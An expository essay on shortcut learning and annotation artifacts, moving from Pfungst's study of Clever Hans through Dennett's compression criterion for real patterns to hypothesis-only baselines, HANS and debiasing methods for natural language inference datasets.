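# Shortcuts and annotation artifacts: patterns that are real in a dataset but not in the world

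## Clever Hans, datasets and what it means to compress them

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who appeared, in 1904, to be able to do arithmetic. He tapped out answers with his hoof, and most of them were right, but he got them from small movements of the person asking the question. The people who tested him left a detailed record. Machine learning researchers have borrowed his name for a similar problem. A trained model can score well on a test by using a regularity that the test happens to share with the training data, then fail in ordinary use, where the regularity is missing. Researchers call a decision rule that relies on such a regularity a shortcut. If the regularity comes from the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the examples, they call it an annotation artifact. These regularities puzzle philosophers as well as trouble engineers, because they are really in the data and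 a learner gains by using them.

### The horse and his questioners

Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes the free shows that a former mathematics teacher called von Osten gave in a courtyard with his horse, Hans. Hans tapped numbers with his right forefoot, nodded for yes and shook his head for no. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time from a watch, and spelled words using a table that gave each letter a row number and a place number. He got bread or carrots for right answers. Von Osten had taught him for about four years with wooden pins and a counting frame, much as one teaches small children. He also let other people question Hans, and some of them got correct answers while he was away, which was strong evidence against fraud.

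In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched the horse over two days and signed a statement that they had found no tricks. They also ruled out unintentional signs of any familiar kind. Many people concluded that Hans could think, though the group had only set out to check for tricks. Stumpf began a more thorough investigation in October, and Pfungst, his co-worker at the university's Psychological Institute, conducted the experiments.

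Pfungst mainly tested Hans with questions to which nobody present knew the answer. He showed Hans numbered cards that only the horse could see. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Pfungst alternated these trials with ordinary ones, in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame a failure on the horse being tired or uncooperative. When von Osten asked the questions, Hans tapped 14 for a card marked 8 that his master had not seen, and 8 when his master had seen it.

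In a second set of trials, Hans wore blinders 15 centimetres square, which kept the questioner out of sight. He strained so hard to see round them that Pfungst had to set aside 11 of the 102 trials as undecided.

| Task | What Pfungst changed | Right answers, ordinary trials | Right answers, changed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | Nobody knew the number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word in a row | Questioner did not know its place | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
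| Adding two numbers | Nobody knew the total | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a requested number | Horse could not see the questioner | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

Small lapses in the method were enough to spoil the result. When Hans was asked 14 calendar questions that the questioner could not answer, he got 4 right, but his keeper was standing by and knew those four dates. In an earlier trial with smaller blinders, it was unclear in 39 of 108 cases whether Hans could see the questioner, and he was right in 72% of those 39. Pfungst reports that several observers counted such cases as ones where Hans could not see, and wrongly concluded that he needed no visual sign.

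Hans was watching the questioner's head. When people asked a question, they bent forward very slightly to look at his hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. Once Pfungst knew this, he could get any answer he liked. He told Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Even stooping to write a note made Hans start tapping.

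Pfungst also used two stopwatches to check whether the questioner's head moved before the horse's foot. It nearly always did when the questioner was Pfungst himself or Schillings, a zoologist who had become the horse's champion. The timings for von Osten were much less consistent, and in one series of eight trials the horse's foot moved first every time. Pfungst attributed this to the extreme smallness of von Osten's movements and the observers' lack of practice. That may be right, but the case does not depend on the timings, because making the head movement on purpose and getting the answer it called for is much stronger evidence.

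Other people made the same jerk as von Osten. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse, tapping with his hand while a volunteer concentrated on a number. Of 25 people, 23 made the movement, seldom by as much as a millimetre and almost always without noticing. So Hans had found a real and widespread pattern in how people behave when they are waiting for a count to finish. The pattern had nothing to do with arithmetic, because the head came up when the taps reached the number the questioner had in mind, whatever that number was.

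Pfungst did not see the early lessons, so he could only infer how Hans came to use the cue. He supposed that the pins, balls and spoken words confused the horse, and that the one constant was von Osten's movement just before the reward. Von Osten did not suspect this. When Hans was off by one, he assumed the horse had miscounted, when in fact the questioner had relaxed a moment too early or too late. Von Osten also kept strictly to his syllabus. Pfungst remarks that if he had skipped ahead and asked for the logarithm of 1000, he would have been surprised to find that Hans had no difficulty with questions he had never studied.

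### Datasets, tests and shortcuts

A *dataset* is the finite set of examples on which people train or test a learner. For Hans, it was the questions people asked him over four years, along with the surroundings of each question and whether he got a carrot afterwards. The *collection process* is everything that decided which examples entered the dataset and how people wrote, photographed or labelled them. For Hans, this included the questioner usually knowing the answer and standing at the horse's right side, where Hans could see him. Von Osten did not think of these as part of the lesson. The *target domain* is the part of the world, or the task, that the dataset is supposed to represent, which for Hans was arithmetic.

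Machine-learning practitioners usually split their data at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. The second part is an *i.i.d. test set* (for "independent and identically distributed"), whose examples come from the same collection process as the training examples. Such a test catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it would not have caught Hans. His noon exhibitions were in effect an i.i.d. test, with new questions in the old surroundings, and he passed it day after day. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the examples a model trained on and those it is given later, and Pfungst deliberately created one with his hidden cards and blinders.

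Most later work on the problem starts from the general account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). They name the Clever Hans effect among the problem's forerunners, and define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions such as real-world use. In a toy example, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the arrangement changed.

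Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location, so the network made no error that its data could have corrected. Only people had shape in mind. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and say that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version by three of the same researchers, defines the failure as a mismatch with our intentions. The location rule would be correct for somebody who wanted to sort pictures by layout, and Hans's rule worked well for finding out what number a person was thinking of.

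So a rule that fails under some shift is not necessarily a shortcut. A classifier trained on photographs won't give sensible outputs on pure noise, but noise has no right answer, and Geirhos and colleagues say a good test under shift should have a well-defined solution. The definition should therefore specify the target domain. From here on, a *shortcut* is a decision rule that does well on i.i.d. test sets but fails in the target domain. Researchers have since found many examples in image classifiers and language models, some as odd as Clever Hans.

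### Prediction and code length

A regularity is a shortcut only relative to someone's purpose. We can also measure its value without considering any purpose, by counting how many bits it saves when we compress the dataset.

Suppose two people have the same hundred pictures, but only one has the labels, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If they share a model that assigns a probability to every possible label, they can agree on a code that uses short codewords for probable labels and long ones for improbable labels. In information theory, the ideal length for a label to which the model gives probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. This is 1 bit at a probability of one half and 2 bits at one quarter, and it approaches zero as the probability approaches 1. A codeword for a single label must be a whole number of bits long,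 but a code for the whole list comes within a bit or two of the ideal total.

Coin tosses show the arithmetic. Take 100 tosses that came up heads 90 times. A model that treats the coin as fair gives every toss probability 0.5, so the record costs 100 bits, the same as copying it out toss by toss. A model that gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1 pays about 0.152 bits for each head and 3.322 for each tail:

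90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.322 ≈ 46.9 bits

The better prediction has cut the message by more than half, but the receiver also needs to know the bias, and the bits used to send it count too. The *description length* of some data is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data given the model. Here the sender can state the number of heads, from 0 to 100, in under 7 bits, so the total is about 54 bits, still shorter than the original message.

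If the next 100 tosses come from a fair coin and split evenly, the fair model again encodes them in 100 bits, but the 90/10 model takes 50 × 0.152 + 50 × 3.322, or about 174 bits. The 90/10 model gives the shorter description only if there are 26 or fewer tails. A regularity that shortens the description of one sample can greatly lengthen the description of another, because each confident prediction that turns out wrong adds many bits.

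Training a classifier is close to this. Cross-entropy, the most common training objective, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. With base-2 logarithms, this is the average number of bits per label in the code just described, so lowering cross-entropy means finding a shorter code for the training labels. In the stars-and-moons pictures, using either location or shape would shorten the code from 1 bit per picture to almost 0.

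The same calculation works for Hans if we simplify by assuming that the right answers run from 1 to 10, all equally common, and ignoring the occasions when he tapped beyond 10. Without any help, sending 100 right answers takes about 332 bits. Now suppose the sender and receiver both watch Hans, and their code gives probability 0.89 to the number he taps (his success rate when he could see the questioner) and splits the rest equally among the other nine. If he is still right 89% of the time, the 100 answers take about 85 bits. If he is wearing the large blinders and is right 6% of the time, the same code takes about 598 bits.

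In the courtyard, the regularity that Hans exploited shortens the message by almost three quarters. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data in fewer bits than a bit-by-bit copy would take, and this one easily qualifies. Once the questioner is out of sight, though, using the same rule is much worse than using none. A regularity can therefore meet Dennett's criterion on one dataset and fail outside it, which leaves open the sense in which it is real.

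For Hans, it is fairly easy to reply that the pattern was real but von Osten was wrong about what it described. It described how questioners behaved, and Pfungst found it again in 23 people who had no part in the lessons. This reply is harder to give when a pattern exists because of how somebody assembled a dataset. The stars in the toy pictures sat at the top right or bottom left because the researchers put them there, and there is no wider population of stars in which to look for the same pattern.

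## When a pattern in data counts as real

Daniel Dennett developed his criterion for real patterns in a debate about beliefs. Some philosophers held that beliefs are things in the head, like blood cells, and others that brain science would show there are none. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a position in between. He argued that to say someone has a belief is to identify a pattern in her behavior, and that the pattern is real because it lets other people predict what she will do. He first applied the idea to a simpler case, rows of printed dots.

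### Dots, bit maps and bets

Dennett printed six pictures, which he called frames, all made by the same program. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. In every row the program alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars side by side, a pattern Dennett named bar code. The program also adds random noise, in varying amounts. The bars are almost perfect in frame D, the noise ratio is 25% in frames A and C, and only noise is visible in frame F.

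Dennett decides whether the bars in a frame are really there by asking how short a message could send the frame to somebody else. Giving the colour of each dot in turn takes 900 bits. This full copy, the *bit map*, works for any frame, patterned or not. A shorter message for frame D would state the rule for bar code and then list the dots that break it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if nothing shorter than a full copy will reproduce it. Conversely, Dennett counts a pattern as real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

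The saving depends on the noise. Suppose 25% noise means that a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing the 225 exceptions would take about 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. A better code gives each dot a probability of 0.75 of having the colour that the bar code predicts. By the same arithmetic as for coin tosses, this needs about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 for the frame, plus a few dozen to state the rule. So the bars in frame A are real, even though listing the exceptions saves nothing. If half the dots are wrong, the best code based on the bars needs all 900 bits, and stating the rule adds more bits without saving any. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* shows the degrees in between with six checkerboard images by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse. Each is 65 KB uncompressed, and they compress to 1, 19, 30,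 46, 58 and 65 KB as the noise increases.

Because of the clause about concocting, a pattern can meet the criterion even if nobody can see it. Dennett points out that if we cut the 900 bits of frame B into groups of four and wrote each group as a base-16 digit, we would have great trouble telling the result from random digits, because groups of four don't line up with bars of ten. The shorter description would still exist, and a creature with different senses might spot the pattern at once.

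One set of data can also contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next item in a series. Jones relies on bar code and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and allows for only 5% errors. Brown calls bar code a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion, yet he is getting just as rich as Brown, perhaps richer, because a simple rule lets him make more bets. Dennett thinks two such patterns could both predict well in the long run while disagreeing on crucial cases, and that there need not be a deeper fact that settles which one is true.

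To make money by betting, Jones and Brown must also do better than chance on data they have not seen. A list of exceptions helps the receiver rebuild a frame exactly, but it doesn't help her predict the next dot. Dennett uses this requirement against astrology, arguing that people have got rich by selling its elaborate system of patterns to others, but never by betting on it. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, counts prediction as Dennett's second criterion, alongside economical description.

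### Gliders

Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each of them on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and all other cells go off. These are the only rules, but some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider, made of five cells, returns to its original shape every four ticks, shifted one cell diagonally. An eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself.

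A glider in the Game of Life can be described in far fewer bits than a cell-by-cell record requires. A record of one glider crossing an otherwise empty grid 200 cells square for 400 ticks contains 16 million cell states. The glider's starting position, heading and phase fit into about 20 bits, and they determine the rest if nothing gets in its way. Dennett also describes a vast arrangement of cells that works as a computer and plays chess. An observer who recognises the chess can guess the next move in her head, while predicting it cell by cell means following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. She will sometimes be wrong, since stray debris can break the machine.

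The Game of Life is a poor guide to datasets in one respect. Every cell is visible, and Dennett remarks that there is no backstage, so the data and the world are the same thing. A dataset is closer to one of Dennett's frames, which he describes as "a finite subset of data, a window on an indefinitely larger world", so what lies outside it matters. Ladyman makes a related complaint about the Game of Life in *Patterns All The Way Up*. A glider appears in only one kind of data, whereas scientists come to accept things as real by several independent routes. Henri Poincaré, who had long doubted that atoms exist, accepted them when different ways of counting them gave matching numbers.

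### Ladyman and Ross's definition

James Ladyman and Don Ross thought Dennett's account admitted too many patterns and made their reality depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), they offered a stricter definition with two conditions. First, the pattern must be projectible. Second, it must have a model that carries information about at least one body of data in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map, and there must be no shallower real pattern from which a physically possible device could compute the same data.

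Suñé and Martínez explain these terms in *Real patterns and indispensability*. One thing *projects* another if we can compute the second from the first, as an astronomer computes a planet's future position from the planets' current positions. A pattern is *projectible* if it supports such computations for many inputs that nobody has observed. Ladyman and Ross add this requirement to exclude a machine that stores only one question and its answer. They refer to a *model* because we have to turn things in the world into strings of symbols before we can compress them, and because sometimes a model is all we have, as with the interior of the Sun.

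*Logical depth* is the number of steps a computer needs to produce a string from the shortest program for it. Description length counts only bits, so it is small for a million digits of pi, even though printing them takes many steps. Suñé and Martínez find depth an unusual choice and use the length of the shortest program instead. The phrase *physically possible device* limits the comparison to observers that physics allows to exist, so a pattern isn't disqualified just because an impossible computer could do without it.

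The clause about shallower patterns is there to remove redundant ones, and Suñé and Martínez show that it does not succeed. They join three random strings of 200 megabytes each into a string A, and let the dataset be two copies of A. Since A occurs twice, it is a real pattern, and so is its first third. Now take that third and add 200 megabytes of fresh noise. The padded string still meets the definition, because it helps to describe the dataset as much as the clean third does, and nothing under 600 megabytes can reproduce the whole dataset. Their repair drops any pattern whose information a simpler one already supplies. Write K(P) for the length of the shortest program that outputs P, and K(D|P) for the shortest that outputs the dataset D when P is given as an input. Then Q is dispensable if there is some P for which

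K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

Suñé and Martínez warn that, under all such definitions, anyone can make a random string into a real pattern by building a "dataset" from two copies of it. They therefore consider the definitions interesting only for bona fide datasets, which come from the world through actual empirical research, but they leave open what exactly makes a dataset bona fide. This is awkward because a researcher who collects and labels photographs is doing actual empirical research and may still have introduced the pattern herself.

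### Green and grue

The word "projectible" goes back to Nelson Goodman, who argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that fitting the observations so far can't tell us which patterns will continue. In his example, a thing is *grue* if someone examines it before some future date, say the start of 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. But someone who projects "grue" instead of "green" expects the first emerald dug up in 2050 to be blue.

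Goodman argued that whether grue is more complicated than green depends on which words we start from. We need a date to define grue in terms of green and blue. But someone brought up on grue and *bleen* (blue if examined before 2050, green otherwise) would need a date to define green, as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise". So we can't choose between the two hypotheses by counting bits until we have settled on a vocabulary. Goodman preferred green because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions that came true.

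In the stars-and-moons pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, shape and location give the same labels within the dataset but may give different ones outside it, just as green and grue agree only until 2050. Entrenchment helps less here than with emeralds, because location is an ordinary concept that people have always used to make successful predictions.

### The cost of interpretation

In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2022) raises a different objection, that scientists often have to interpret their measurements before there is anything to compress, and the interpretation can supply the pattern. According to the Santa Fe Institute, his example is a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, as a warning to their colleagues, and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking.

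A key that lists which dots to flip can turn 900 random dots into a perfect bar code, which compresses to almost nothing. But the key itself takes about 900 bits, and a person who leaves it out of the count will wrongly think she has discovered a pattern. Millhouse therefore holds that a system really has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation under which the pattern appears in it.

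This penalises patterns that only a long program can extract, and is a useful addition to Dennett's criterion. It does little to rule out shortcuts, though, because they tend to be easy to extract. A program that finds a star's position in a picture is very short, and probably shorter than one that recognises its shape.

The argument over the right test continues in Millhouse, Petersen and Ross's *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), a preprint of his chapter, Wallace ties the reality of a pattern to the explanatory power and predictive reliability of the theories that include it. Fluids are real on this view because physicists cannot in practice do without them. Ladyman holds that nothing is real without projectibility. McAllister argues that neither prediction nor economy of description can separate real patterns from bogus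 ones. Wallace and Ladyman both rely more on prediction than on compression, so it matters what the predictions are about.

### What "the data" refers to

In an interview with the University of Arizona College of Information Science, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse explains that information theory has criteria for whether a pattern is present in data, and that Dennett adapts them to assess whether it is present in the world. A *dataset artifact* is a regularity that the collection process puts into a dataset and that the target domain lacks, so it causes trouble at exactly this step. The trouble can be put as a short argument:

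1. A pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data in fewer bits than the bit map.
2. A dataset artifact lets someone describe the data in fewer bits than the bit map.
3. So a dataset artifact is real.

The conclusion follows only if "the data" means the same thing throughout. Suppose a researcher pays people to write 1,000 sentences about photographs, half of them true and half false. The writers often make a sentence false by adding "not", as the writers of some language inference datasets did. The rule "false if it contains *not*, otherwise true" is right for 90% of these sentences. Suppose also that the rule is right for half of the things people ordinarily say about photographs.

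If "the data" means the dataset, the artifact is a real pattern, because it compresses the labels of these 1,000 sentences. The labels alone take 1,000 bits. With the rule they take about 470, plus about 16 bits to specify one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 and a few dozen for the rest of the rule. A saving this large is not due to chance. For any code fixed in advance, at most one random list in 2ᵏ comes out shorter by *k* bits or more, so even a 30-bit saving would have a probability of at most about one in a billion. Something in the collection process must have produced the regularity, and here it was the writers' habit.

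If "the data" means future samples from the same process, the artifact is still real. New sentences from the same writers, following the same instructions, will show the same habit, and the rule will still save half a bit per label. An i.i.d. test set consists of such samples, so somebody who uses the rule to bet on its labels is in Jones's position and will do well.

If "the data" means the target domain, the artifact does not compress it. When the rule is right only half the time there, no code based on it can save any bits, and the code fitted to the dataset uses 1.74 bits per label, as the 90/10 model did on a fair coin.

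| What "the data" means | Bits per label with the dataset's code | Real by Dennett's criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | 0.47 | Yes |
| Future samples from the same process | 0.47 | Yes |
| The target domain | 1.74 | No |

Someone who concludes that "not" is a sign of falsehood in general, based on the saving measured on the dataset, is making a claim about the target domain, where they haven't measured it.

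Dennett writes only of "some data", which could have any of these meanings. His remark about the window suggests that he would look beyond the frame, but the dots there could come from the same program or from somewhere else. He also made a second set of frames by a different process, scattering dots around five centres and then sharpening the contrast step by step. This created what he calls "artifact" edges, some of which fall one dot away from where bar code would put them. He argued that it can be rational to ignore which process made a frame and keep using bar code. That is sound advice while both processes keep running as before, but people who rely on a dataset artifact get into difficulty when the process changes.

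Requiring a pattern to be projectible rules out only the narrowest meaning of "real", under which a pattern need only describe the finite dataset. A model that has memorised a list of random labels can reproduce the list but can't predict the next label, so it has no projectible pattern. The habit with "not" does predict the next label, provided the next sentence comes from the same writers. Projectibility requires a pattern to hold for unobserved cases, but it doesn't specify whether those include sentences by other writers.

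Ladyman and Ross's other condition doesn't settle this either. It requires a pattern to carry information about at least one body of data, and the writers' next thousand sentences would qualify as one. Ladyman and Ross's rule against redundant patterns can even count against the pattern people wanted. In the stars-and-moons pictures, location alone determines the label. If location is also the simpler pattern, it makes shape redundant for anyone who looks only at those pictures. Shape can still count as real only because there are other pictures.

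One solution is to name the target domain first, as the definition of a shortcut does, and then apply the criterion to that domain. This works, and Ladyman already accepts something similar for scientific objects, since the gas laws don't apply when a few particles drift in a vast volume. But someone has to decide what the dataset is for, and the number of bits saved doesn't help them decide.

The answer may not be simple even when the domain is named. Suppose half of a model's input sentences come from the paid writers and half from ordinary speakers. The rule is then right 70% of the time, and a code set for 70% would need 0.88 bits per label, so the pattern is real in this domain by Dennett's criterion. A model that keeps the odds it learned from the dataset needs 1.10 bits per label, which is more than it would need if it ignored the word.

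## Language inference data whose labels can be guessed from half the question

Real writers also made sentences false by adding "not", like those in the last example, when they created data for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A program receives a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and has to label the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is definitely not true, and *neutral* if it might be true. Since the label describes how the two sentences relate, nobody should be able to tell it from the hypothesis alone.

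### How workers wrote the hypotheses

Samuel Bowman and colleagues released the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) in 2015. They used captions of Flickr photographs as premises and paid online workers to read each caption and write three sentences, one for each label. The instructions gave the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and a report on the 9/11 attacks.

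In 2018 two groups trained classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta, Bowman and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple classifier based only on which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network that processes the words in order. Both classifiers did far better than always choosing the most common label.

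| Held-out data | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Each label has its own vocabulary, which Gururangan and colleagues trace to ways of writing a sentence quickly. To write something certainly true, a worker could make the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal, a guitar to an instrument, a beach to "outdoors", and exact numbers to "some" or "at least". For a neutral sentence, a worker could add a detail that the caption left open, using words such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". An easy way to contradict a caption was to say that the people in it were asleep, which rules out almost any activity, or that nobody was there. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues,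 2020) reports that 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" in the SNLI training set are contradictions.

The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer, perhaps because workers often wrote them by deleting words from the premise. About 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

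Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the worked example primed workers to adopt some of these habits. It contains "animals" and "outdoors", and its neutral sentence adds a purpose, as many of the workers' neutral sentences do. They also stress that the artifacts don't make any single example wrong. A sentence saying that everyone is asleep does contradict a caption about people dancing. The problem is that workers wrote such sentences much more often for contradiction than for the other labels.

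### What the pattern saves

The accuracy figures can be turned into bits. If the three labels are equally common, each costs log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, without a model. Take a guesser that has only the hypothesis and is right 67% of the time, like fastText. It gives its chosen label a probability of 0.67 and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Its average cost per label is

0.67 × 0.578 + 0.33 × 2.599 ≈ 1.245 bits

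This saves about 0.34 bits per label. A guesser with the same accuracy would save more if it were rightly more confident about some sentences than others, so 0.34 is the minimum for any guesser with that accuracy whose probabilities match its success rate. The labels of SNLI's roughly 550,000 training pairs take about 870,000 bits to encode without a model, and the guesser saves about 187,000 bits, or 23 kilobytes. On MultiNLI, where its accuracy is 53.9%, the saving is only 0.13 bits per label.

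The sender must also transmit the classifier. If fastText stores ten 32-bit numbers for each of 20,000 words and word pairs, that takes 6.4 million bits, 34 times the 187,000 bits saved. But any shorter description satisfies Dennett's criterion, and a plain list of tell-tale words takes far fewer bits than the classifier. An entry needs about 16 bits for the word, as in the example with "not", 2 for the label and perhaps 8 for the strength of the link, or 26 in all. In a sample of 133,629 pairs from SNLI, "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, and 84% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions, as Proebsting and Poliak found in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). That one entry saves about 1,400 bits. The 187,000 bits would be enough for some 7,000 entries, and a list would need far fewer to be worth sending.

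*Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) uses a code that transmits the labels without transmitting the classifier's parameters. The sender and receiver both have the sentences and the same training program, and they start from identical untrained models. The sender transmits the first 64 labels without help from a model, at 1.585 bits each. Both sides train on those labels, use the resulting model to encode the next block, then train again on everything sent so far and repeat. The bits needed to learn a pattern are therefore counted as extra bits for the early labels. On a sample of MultiNLI, the labels took about half as many bits as they did without any input, or about three quarters as many when the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence.

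The saving per label is called *usable information*. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define it as the bits per label that a given kind of model needs without the input, minus the bits it needs with the input. The kind of model matters because an ordinary classifier can't use an encrypted sentence, even though encryption destroys none of the sentence's information in Shannon's sense. *Data Checklist* (2024) reports 0.969 bits per label of usable information in complete SNLI pairs. Our guesser's 0.34 is about a third of that, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. When all words are masked except those the premise and hypothesis share, the usable information is 0.289 bits.

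Ethayarajh and colleagues state that the measure assumes the training data and the data used to estimate it come from the same distribution, so it cannot show whether the pattern holds in data collected differently.

### How far the pattern reaches

The annotators' habits carry over to other subjects. The classifiers are only slightly less accurate on MultiNLI's unfamiliar genres than on the genres they trained on, although the premises come from quite different kinds of text.

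Changing how people make the hypotheses can remove the pattern. Poliak and colleagues ran their test on ten datasets, including MPE, which, like SNLI, uses Flickr captions as premises. MPE's hypotheses are simplified versions of other captions, and people labeled the pairs afterward. The hypothesis-only network scored 42.4% on MPE, no better than always choosing the most common label. It also failed to beat that baseline on three other datasets whose hypotheses no worker had written to fit a label. All four datasets have at most about 10,000 pairs, so the network could have missed a weak pattern. Still, the contrast with SNLI suggests that the pattern depends more on the writing task than on the photographs.

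Models can succeed from the hypothesis alone for quite different reasons. In FN+, a dataset made by swapping words in sentences, many of the false hypotheses are ungrammatical. On the SPR dataset, the hypothesis-only network reached 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%, beating the best published system that used both sentences. SPR's hypotheses include "Experts were sentient", which is true, and "The campaign was sentient", which is false, and people can judge both without a premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, since the network has learned a regularity of the world.

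It is harder to test whether the pattern holds in ordinary text, because a sentence has no label until somebody pairs it with a premise. The SNLI classifier would probably label "The man is sleeping" a contradiction. That label is usually right in SNLI because workers wrote such sentences in response to captions about people doing things. If the premise were about a man taking a nap, the sentence would be an entailment. How often "sleeping" signals a contradiction therefore depends on who pairs the sentences and why. The hypothesis-only studies used inference datasets, so the conclusion that the pattern fails in ordinary use rests on this argument rather than on a measurement.

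### Test items that break the cue

Several groups have built test items on which a learned shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied a cue that involves both sentences. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made only of words from the premise, and 261 contradict it. The researchers wrote templates to generate a test set, HANS, in which half the items follow the rule and half break it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor", even though the second sentence uses only words from the first.

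McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest language models. All four did almost perfectly on the HANS items that follow the rule, but mostly scored below 10% on the items that break it, where random guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test but 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Among MultiNLI's overlapping pairs, 89% are labeled entailment. A code based on that probability would use about 1.69 bits per label on HANS, compared with 1 bit for a code that treats both labels as equally likely.

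People can answer most of these items correctly. Three linguists averaged 97%, and online workers averaged 76%. The workers did about equally well whichever label was correct, so they were probably not using the overlap rule.

Training on MultiNLI did little to discourage the overlap rule. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could keep the overlap rule and learn a second rule about negation. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, about 8% of the training set, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's MultiNLI score hardly changed. But the added examples could also create new shortcuts. When the only passive sentences added were ones where the hypothesis didn't follow from the premise, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences where it did follow.

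Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. The best of the three inference models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. A model that relied only on fastText's cues would have got every hard item wrong, so this model was clearly using the premise as well. Liu and colleagues chose harder items, in which every tell-tale phrase points to a wrong label. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, scored 75.8% on them and 98.9% on items where the phrases point to the right label.

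Some of that gap may come from labelling errors in the test set rather than from the model. If "Nobody" nearly always marks a contradiction, a "Nobody" sentence with another label is more likely than most to be mislabelled. Ethayarajh and colleagues found mislabelled pairs among SNLI's most difficult items.

### Attempts to remove the pattern

Deleting the giveaway examples from the training data helps little. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair containing a phrase that appeared with one label at least about 70% of the time, which left 43.8% of SNLI. For ESIM, an older inference model, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 68.8% on the hard items and fell from 97.6% to 88.2% on the easy items. The gap narrowed mainly because the model got worse at the easy ones. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deletion can also create new giveaways. If somebody deletes every contradiction containing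 "no", the word becomes a sign that the sentence is not a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

Another approach keeps the examples but changes the training. In product-of-experts training, a researcher first trains a model on the hypothesis alone, then combines its probabilities with the main model's, so that the main model gains little by learning to guess labels from the hypothesis. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, used a simpler version that gives less weight to training pairs on which the hypothesis-only model is confident. Accuracy on SNLI was 89.1%, against 89.3% for ordinary training, and agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%.

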